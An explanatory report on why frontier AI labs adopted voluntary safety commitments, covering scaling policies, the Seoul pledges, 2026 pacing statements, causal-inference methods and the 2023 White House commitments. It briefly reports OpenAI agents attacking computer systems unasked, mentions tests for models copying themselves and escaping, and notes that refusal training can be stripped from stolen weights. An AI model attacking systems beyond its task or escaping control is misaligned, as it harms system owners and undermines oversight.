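# What caused frontier AI labs to adopt their safety commitments

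## What have frontier labs promised, and when?

In frontier AI safety commitments, the companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and in some cases hold back a model they cannot make safe. The first joint commitments came in July 2023, when seven companies made eight promises to the US government. Since then, many companies have written their own safety policies, 16 signed pledges at a summit in Seoul, and the heads of four rival labs endorsed slower development on a single Saturday in September 2026. Almost none of this was legally required at the time. People disagree about why companies with strong commercial reasons to move fast made these promises. The reason matters because companies may drop a promise made under government pressure once the pressure ends, or one copied from a competitor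 once the competitor abandons it.

### Labs, laws and pledges to governments

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The most often mentioned are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also train large models. The definition is loose, and the signatories of safety commitments include companies well outside it. IBM and Samsung Electronics both signed the Seoul pledges, though few people would call either a frontier lab.

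A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required when the company made it. A promise still counts as voluntary if a president asked for it in person. The date matters because laws now require some of what companies used to do by choice. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it pointed to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, under which governments have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A lab that publishes such a framework today is partly complying with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets these rules. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own practices, including those that go further than the law.

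The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 are the earliest pledge that the labs negotiated jointly with a government. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* that the companies had agreed to no common set of tests and that nobody could enforce the promises. The companies also did not name any ability so dangerous that they would stop if a model had it.

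The Seoul pledges of 21 May 2024 filled that gap, at least on paper. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the 16 signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. But the pledges allowed them to change their approach later if they gave reasons, and to withhold details that were too commercially sensitive.

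### How a scaling policy works

The Seoul signatories promised frameworks known as scaling policies, which a few labs already had. A scaling policy is a company's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. "Scaling" means making models more capable, largely by training them with more computing power. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

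METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, explained the reasoning behind these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, when the group was still called ARC Evals. Under such a policy, a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue development. People who think AI could be catastrophic and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept this rule, because development stops only if tests find the danger. METR stressed that this argument depends on the tests being accurate.

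Help with biological weapons is the standard example, and version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) described it in some detail. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2, meaning that the model might provide some weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

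Anthropic promised to test models for that threshold each time their "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better methods) had grown fourfold. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. Biosecurity experts would help design the tests. Testers might begin with multiple-choice questions and move to harder tasks only if the model did well. They also had to get around the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, because someone who stole the weights could probably remove that habit for less than 1% of the original training cost.

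Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning of danger with a sixfold margin in effective compute. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the tests should raise an alarm from 10 units onward. A model that raised no alarm at 9 units would next be tested at 36, four times as much, and would raise the alarm then, before reaching 60. The margin proved hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in the public log of changes to its policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to show the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

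A model at level 3 would need two sets of safeguards. Before training it further, Anthropic would need security that made criminals and terrorist groups unlikely to steal the weights, and made theft significantly expensive even for a state. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, leading experts in the relevant weapons would have to spend at least many dozens of hours trying and failing to get seriously useful help from it. Automated filters would then check for misuse.

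Anthropic said that if the safeguards were not ready, it would pause training and examine the model more closely. If the alarm proved false, the company would write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to level 3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

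The threshold proved less clear in practice than in the document. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, as well as filters that block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive.

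Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, Firstpost reported, in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

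Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

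### Statements about pace

The pacing statements of 12 September 2026 concern the speed of development as a whole, whereas a scaling policy slows a company down only when a model crosses a particular threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask for a halt to training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab with access like an employee's, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, since the other two depend on other companies and on governments.

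The other three endorsements were much shorter. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, posted that the direction was correct and that the details needed work. Neither Musk nor Hassabis named a step that his company would take, but Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

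Two months later, OpenAI acted on this. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In between, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It treated full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration.

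*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July 2026, is easy to confuse with these because its name is similar, but it was a request by individuals and bound no company. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

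### Chronology

The table gives the main commitments and revisions. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The UK government added organisations to its official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) on 7 February 2025. One entry for August 2026 is a plan rather than a finished policy. Constantin (2026) reported it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, after OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

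| Date | Commitment | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments: eight promises on testing, security and disclosure | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, with a promise to pause | Anthropic |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI |
| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind |
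| 21 May 2024 | Seoul pledges: set thresholds and publish a safety framework | The seven companies of July 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai |
| 15 October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0: routine tests every six months instead of three | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Safety frameworks around the time of the summit in France | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft); Google DeepMind revised its own |
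| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2: "High" and "Critical" thresholds | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Google DeepMind |
| 24 February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0: no promise to pause; safety goals and risk reports | Anthropic |
| 28 May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, on compliance with new laws | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
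| 12 September 2026 | Pacing statements | The heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| 28 September 2026 | Guidelines for safety cases in frontier training | OpenAI |
| 16 November 2026 | Pilot of embedded outside assessments | OpenAI |

OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's, four days before the Seoul pledges. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that both companies had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, a common account that fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind.

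### Proposed causes

Six explanations are on offer, and several may be true of the same commitment:

- Researchers outside the companies worked out what a good safety policy would contain and persuaded the labs to adopt one.
- Governments pressed for promises, with the prospect of legislation behind the request.
- Employees pushed their own companies from within, through argument, open letters and resignations.
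- Labs imitated their competitors, because once one company had a policy the others looked careless without one.
- Companies wanted to protect their reputations with customers, the public and lawmakers, or to forestall regulation, which means adopting voluntary rules in order to make a law less likely, later or weaker.
- The leaders of the labs believed that the dangers were real and acted on that belief.

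## How can the causes of a commitment be established?

Each of the six explanations may correctly explain one part of a commitment but not the rest. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul pledges, and the summit may well explain the timing. But it may not explain why the company wanted a framework, what it put in the framework, or whether it has kept to it since.

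### Four things to explain

Different causes can explain whether a company makes a safety commitment, when it does so, how the commitment is worded, and whether the company keeps it.

Whatever led companies to publish safety policies left them a lot of choice over the contents, because the policies differ in what they commit to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight say when the company would halt development, and seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. Cohere's policy is barely a scaling policy, since it sets no thresholds and deals largely with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

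A company's reasons for keeping a promise can differ from its reasons for making it. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt formal structures because the people around them expect it, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Those structures may then have little to do with the daily work. A promise can also create new reasons for keeping it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had hoped its policy would act as an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests. If that is right, the policy helped cause Anthropic to keep part of it, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote the policy.

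### Triggers, background conditions and overdetermination

A trigger is an event that sets something off at a particular time. A background condition is a lasting circumstance without which the trigger would have had no effect. When a dropped match starts a forest fire after a dry summer, the match is the trigger and the dry summer is the background condition. The deadline that companies accepted at the Seoul summit is a plausible trigger for the frameworks that appeared around February 2025. One background condition was that researchers and three labs had already shown what such a framework could look like. People who credit the summit and people who credit the researchers may therefore both be right.

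Overdetermination is harder to deal with. An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes were present and each would have been enough alone. The usual test of a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose that in July 2023 a lab's employees and the White House were each pressing hard enough to get a safety promise. The lab would still have promised something if either one had not pressed, so by this test neither was a cause, even though together they produced the promise.

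Describing the outcome more exactly sometimes helps to identify its causes. Employees might have won a promise of some kind, but they would probably not have got seven companies to make the same eight promises on the same Friday. The White House could therefore have caused the date and the shared text even if the companies would have promised something anyway. This does not always work, because two pressures can favour the same date and wording.

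### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event that cannot be rerun, as historians and political scientists often have to do. The researcher works out what traces each rival explanation should have left, then looks for them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted the tests into four kinds in 1997, and Andrew Bennett later arranged them by whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. The table follows the version in *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), which is adapted from Bennett.

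| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little; rivals lose a little | It loses a little |
| Hoop | It stays in the running; rivals lose somewhat | It is out |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed; rivals lose a lot | It loses somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed; rivals are out | It is out |

The three-month gap between Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's is weak evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic. A company copying a competitor might well take three months, but so might one that was already working on its own framework or responding to the same outside pressure as Anthropic.

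The claim that Anthropic adopted its policy because of METR's public post on responsible scaling policies fails a hoop test, because a cause must come before its effect. METR dates the post 26 September 2023, and Anthropic published its policy on 19 September. A slightly different claim, that METR's researchers persuaded Anthropic in private before either document appeared, passes the same test, so it is important to state an explanation exactly before testing it.

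A hypothetical example of a smoking gun is an internal OpenAI message from October 2023 instructing staff to write a framework because Anthropic now had one. Such a message would almost prove that imitation played a part, but failing to find one would prove very little, since companies rarely publish their internal messages.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and this example is also invented. Suppose Google DeepMind opened its complete planning records for the framework. If they showed that the company had planned a September 2024 release and then moved it to May, with the Seoul summit as the only reason given, they would prove the summit explanation of the date and rule out its rivals. If they showed that the company had fixed the May date before anyone there knew when the summit would be, they would rule out the summit explanation. As Collier notes, researchers more often reach this certainty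 by combining several weaker tests.

The table's categories are less firm than they look. Collier warns that the same piece of evidence can count as one test or another, depending on what the researcher assumes. For example, OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic. If writing a scaling policy takes at least six months, OpenAI must have started before Anthropic published, and the explanation that it began after seeing Anthropic's policy fails a hoop test. If a small team can write one in six weeks, the three-month gap is only a straw in the wind. Researchers therefore need an estimate of how long such policies take to write as much as they need the dates.

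Collier teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes rules out the human suspects in a horse trainer's death, leaving the horse. Elimination works there because one blow killed the trainer. It works badly for safety commitments, which can have several causes at once, so proving one does not rule out the others. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The list of six may also be incomplete.

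### A Bayesian example

Bayesian reasoning replaces pass and fail with degrees of confidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reworked Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites in this way, because they think it a better foundation than the four tests. The researcher starts with a prior, meaning how probable each explanation seemed before the evidence came in. The next step is to estimate how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. For two rivals, the rule is:

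new odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence under the first explanation ÷ chance of the evidence under the second)

Google DeepMind, for example, released its framework in the week before the Seoul summit. One possible explanation is that the company timed the release for the summit. A second is that it published when the document was ready, and the summit made no difference. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

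- Prior: 40% for the summit and 60% for readiness, or odds of 2 to 3.
- If the summit set the date, the chance of a release in that particular week might be 50%. The company could also have published earlier, at the summit itself or just after it.
- If readiness set the date, and the release could have fallen in any of 40 weeks with equal chance, the chance of that week is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.
- The evidence is therefore 20 times as likely under the summit explanation (50 ÷ 2.5).
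- The new odds are 2 × 20 to 3, or 40 to 3, which makes the summit explanation about 93% probable.

A reader who initially gave the summit explanation only a 10% probability would end at about 69%. Another reader might object that the 40 weeks were not equally likely, because companies prefer to make announcements in May for unrelated reasons. If that raises the chance of the same timing without the summit's influence from 2.5% to 10%, the evidence is only five times as likely under the summit explanation, and a reader who started at 40% ends at about 77%. Readers still have to choose the figures themselves, but two people who disagree can use the calculation to find which number they disagree about.

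The same result applies when the date is the only evidence. Suppose the question is why Google DeepMind adopted a framework at all. One hypothesis is that the summit caused it, and the other is that Anthropic's example caused it and the summit only set the date. Both make a release in that week about equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the date barely changes the odds. It is easy to mistake such a coincidence of dates for proof of why a company acted.

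The example assumes that only one of the two explanations can be true, but the company might have both finished the document and hurried it out for the summit. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) stresses that Bayes' rule still holds in such cases. One workable approach is to compare four cases (summit alone, readiness alone, both, neither) and give each its own prior.

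### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Internal documents from the time are the best evidence, because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out and were mostly not writing for the public. But executives who expect a lawsuit write carefully, and when a lawsuit makes messages public, the two sides have chosen which ones to quote.

Dated drafts can show that a clause appeared the day after a call from an official, or that a lab had written most of its policy before a competitor announced one. The public mostly has only finished versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six finished versions between September 2023 and April 2026. These show what changed between two dates, but the reasons for the change come from the company itself.

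Participants know things that no document records, including what the people involved feared. But they forget, and their interests can bias what they say. Their accounts deserve more trust when they are detailed and given soon after the events, when they go against the speaker's interests, or when people with opposing interests agree. Public statements are weaker evidence than these accounts because companies write them to make an impression, often with help from a communications team.

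The timing of a commitment is easy to check and hard to fake, but it is much more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A policy cannot have been a response to a later event. An event shortly before a policy is only weak evidence of a cause, because so much happened in AI between 2023 and 2026 that nearly every announcement closely followed some event.

Comparing companies that faced a pressure with companies that did not should provide the best evidence, as the equivalent comparison does in medicine. It comes last here because companies that did not face the pressure are so hard to find. There are only a few frontier labs, and the same summits, news stories and bills reached all of them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published a framework and which have not, but every company on it signed the Seoul pledges, so it cannot show whether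 those that published would have done so without signing. It does show that signing was not enough to make a company publish, since six of the 20 signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had published no framework when METR compiled the list.

This order is a default. A public admission that embarrasses the company making it can be worth more than a bland internal memo.

### How interested accounts lean

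Executives tend to overstate their own convictions and their influence on competitors, and to understate pressure from officials, employees and customers, because acting on principle makes a better story than responding to pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in early 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first to release a responsible scaling policy and that within a few months the other companies "all followed suit". That fits OpenAI, but not the others. When METR first compared these policies in August 2024, almost a year after Anthropic released its own, there were only three to cover. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took about 17 months, by which time they had promised two governments that they would publish. Anthropic's own statement on the Paris summit of February 2025 had welcomed the safety plans that companies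 committed to "in advance of the Summit", which connects the plans to governments in a way that Amodei's account did not.

Anthropic may still have had influence, but Amodei's account is weak evidence of how much, because it relies on the order of events.

A company's account is biased differently when it weakens a promise, because it then has reason to point to circumstances outside its control. In February 2026 Anthropic blamed unclear test results, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the main justification was that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not. It also reports another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because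 doing so could require costly safeguards or even a pause. That admission deserves some extra weight because it reflects badly on the company's risk assessments, though it also helped to justify the change.

Advocates tend to credit persuasion for the commitments. METR writes that it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023. This may well be true, but a research group that depends on supporters has a strong incentive to believe that its ideas influenced the industry. Officials have a similar incentive to credit their own summits and meetings. Campaigners for binding laws, unlike executives, tend to describe voluntary promises as mostly public relations, which strengthens their case for legislation. Employees who left in protest may overstate how cynical their former managers were, or how much their own protests achieved.

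### How practices spread among firms

Sociologists faced a similar problem when they asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted in 2000) describes three mechanisms. Coercive change happens when organisations respond to pressure from governments or others they depend on, whether or not a law requires it. Mimetic change happens when organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem to know. Normative change happens when people with the same professional training carry the same standards from one employer to another.

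The table sorts the proposed causes on this scheme and adds the kind of trace that would help to tell them apart.

| Proposed cause | Mechanism | What it should leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Normative | Ideas and phrases that researchers were circulating before the company's text existed |
| Government pressure | Coercive | Releases close to official deadlines; wording from officials' drafts |
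| Employees | Mostly normative | Changes soon after staff protests, or after staff arrive from another lab |
| Imitation of competitors | Mimetic | Structure or wording borrowed from a competitor; internal talk of catching up |
| Reputation and forestalling regulation | Mostly coercive | More promises when a bill is advancing, fewer once it has failed |
| Leaders' convictions | No clear place | Costly steps that nobody had asked for |

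Some of these placements are debatable. A company that makes a promise to head off a law is responding to coercion that has not happened yet, and one that worries about its reputation may copy its best-regarded competitor. DiMaggio and Powell also linked imitation to unclear goals and uncertain technology. That description fits AI safety testing, where Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own threshold. It is therefore reasonable to expect imitation among the labs, but this is not evidence that it happened.

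The scheme is least useful for studying leaders' convictions, because it explains why organisations become similar but does little to explain why the first one acts. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, no competitor had a scaling policy for it to copy.

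## Did the White House cause the July 2023 commitments?

The White House almost certainly caused seven companies to make the same eight promises on the same day. Officials called the companies in, asked for drafts, sent at least one draft back and hosted the signing. It is harder to establish how much the promises changed what the companies did, because the leading labs were already doing much of what they promised.

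### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months AI had become a political subject. President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him the chatbot in March 2023, according to a WIRED profile carried by Magzter. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but no lab paused.

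Biden discussed AI with his council of science advisers on 4 April. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be," as Miller (2023) reported in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address the risks*. That month Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. She urged them to consider watermarking, which adds hidden marks that identify AI-made content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

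On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Beaver County Radio, *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*). The White House readout (2023) lists three topics: openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and security against attackers. The chief executives committed only to further talks. AI companies had already agreed to a public evaluation of their systems (Akin Gump, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*, 2023), which took place at a hacker convention in August. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris mentioned possible new regulations and said she expected follow-up "in the weeks to come".

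Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee 12 days later and asked Congress for safety standards, independent audits, and an agency to license the most capable models. One of his examples of a safety test was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Later that month OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it.

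The public alarm helps explain why the White House acted and why the labs were so willing to talk. It explains less about the content of the commitments, which include no pause and don't mention extinction. ChatGPT was also a common cause, since it both worried officials and put pressure on the companies.

### Who wrote the text?

The most specific public account of the drafting comes from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who spoke in January 2024 on a panel recorded in the World Economic Forum's *360 on AI Regulations* (2024). According to FedScoop's *Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI 'homework' from White House helped speed pace of action*, he said officials gave the four companies "homework assignments" at the May meeting. Each had until the end of the month to show what it was prepared to do about safety, security and transparency. Microsoft submitted its draft early, on a Sunday. On Monday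 morning Prabhakar and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called to congratulate Smith on being first and tell him his grade was "Incomplete". They wanted Microsoft to build on the draft.

If Smith's account is accurate, a company wrote the first draft and officials then pushed for more. He had some reason to flatter the White House, since Prabhakar was on the same panel and Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government. But other participants gave compatible accounts. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the White House brought in the chief executives to discuss the need for commitments, worked with them on the content, and secured the commitments in July. Meta's Nick Clegg called it a "White House-led process", and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described it as "coordinated by the White House". Because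 companies usually understate government pressure, these statements are some evidence that the White House led the process. They are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be, because they were made on the day of a White House ceremony, when crediting the White House was polite.

Without the drafts, one can trace only a few of the ideas, and the evidence points to different sources. Watermarking is the most likely to have been an official request, because Neuberger raised it in April and it was not among the three topics listed for the May meeting. But the March open letter had also called for watermarking, and Google announced on 10 May that it would mark images made with its own tools. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of public reports on each model, sometimes called model cards. That term comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of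 them then at Google.

The clause on self-replication probably came from the labs or from researchers close to them. OpenAI had let METR test GPT-4 for this ability before its release, and Altman raised it in the Senate. It was a specialist concern in early 2023, and none of the three topics in the readout leads naturally to it. Someone in government may still have written the wording.

Officials' ideas may also have come partly from people close to the labs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, had brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and those staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These ties are a reason to doubt that government pressure was fully separate from the influence of outside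 researchers. They do not show who drafted the commitments, and Matheny had left the White House by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared.

### What was new in the eight commitments?

The table compares each promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) with what the seven companies were already doing. The judgments are approximate because the companies' practices varied so much.

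| Commitment | Practice before July 2023 | What the text added | Limited to future models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Common at the leading labs | A list of dangers to examine, with outside experts, for every major release in scope | Yes |
| Sharing information on risks | Limited among competitors | A forum for shared standards and warnings | No |
| Protecting model weights | Companies already guarded trade secrets | A programme to detect insider threats | Yes |
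| Rewards for reporting flaws | Common for software bugs, rare for unsafe model behaviour | Bounties or contests that cover AI systems | Yes |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Some companies had tools or had announced them | Marking by all seven, and tools to detect their own content | Yes |
| Reporting what models can and cannot do | OpenAI and some others published reports | Reports for every significant release in scope, including safety tests | Yes |
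| Research on risks to society | Common | Very little | No |
| AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Common | Very little | No |

Some of what the labs promised was already normal at OpenAI. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, the company hired more than 50 outside experts to attack the model and published a long report on its dangers. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* observed that many established companies already used independent testers and that leaders in the field already discussed their models' limitations. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo "in some cases", implying that in others they would not. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, welcomed them as a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

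The promise on bounties, for example, was partly new. OpenAI had started a bug bounty programme in April 2023 but excluded reports about what its models could be made to say. The July text gives unsafe behaviour as an example of a weakness worth rewarding people for finding. But it also lets companies add their AI systems to an existing programme, so a company that already had one could have complied without much change.

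The biggest limit is in the "Scope" paragraph, which says that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. On the day of the signing, these commitments covered no publicly available model. A company well behind OpenAI could have released several more models before the main testing and reporting duties applied to any of them.

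The word "current" makes the limit ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promises would cover almost every large new model within a year or two, as ordinary models overtook GPT-4. If the frontier moves with each release, the promises cover only models better than everything on the market, so they would never apply to a company that stayed in second place. The list of named models supports the first reading, which is also more sensible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* took the promises to cover the next generation of models.

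The White House also published a fact sheet, which described stronger commitments than the detailed text contains. In the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "before their release" and to telling users when content is AI-generated. The detailed text never states that testing must come before release, and its promise to mark AI-generated content covers only audio and images. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted the lack of text watermarks. They also found no rule on how test results should affect a decision to release a model, and no position on whether companies should let the public download their weights. Meta had made the weights of its Llama 2 model available for download on 18 July, three days before the ceremony. The promise to protect weights covers only "unreleased"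 ones, so Meta could sign without changing its approach.

These gaps are easy to explain if officials needed seven companies to sign and each could refuse, and harder to explain if the White House dictated the terms.

### What leverage did officials have?

No statute required safety testing of AI models, and officials could not threaten to penalize a company for declining to take part, though they had other ways to make refusal uncomfortable. Buchanan acknowledged a year later that the government still lacked authority to compel public disclosure of training data or to require more secure AI systems.

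The most credible threat was an executive order. The fact sheet said one was being prepared, and Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, promised executive action "in the weeks ahead". The order he signed on 30 October, which his successor later revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. That legal tool was therefore available in July, but it is unclear whether officials mentioned it to the companies in the spring. In FedScoop's account, Smith remembered a homework assignment and a grade, but no threats.

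Bills in Congress were a weaker threat. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, planned to introduce legislation, but no bill was close to passing. Several of the companies were also asking for a law. As O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, Microsoft used the day of the signing to support licences for highly capable models. It is hard to frighten a company with a rule it says it wants. Smaller competitors feared such rules more, because they thought that the cost of complying would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. (Whether the companies hoped that promises would lead to a milder law is a separate question, about forestalling regulation.)

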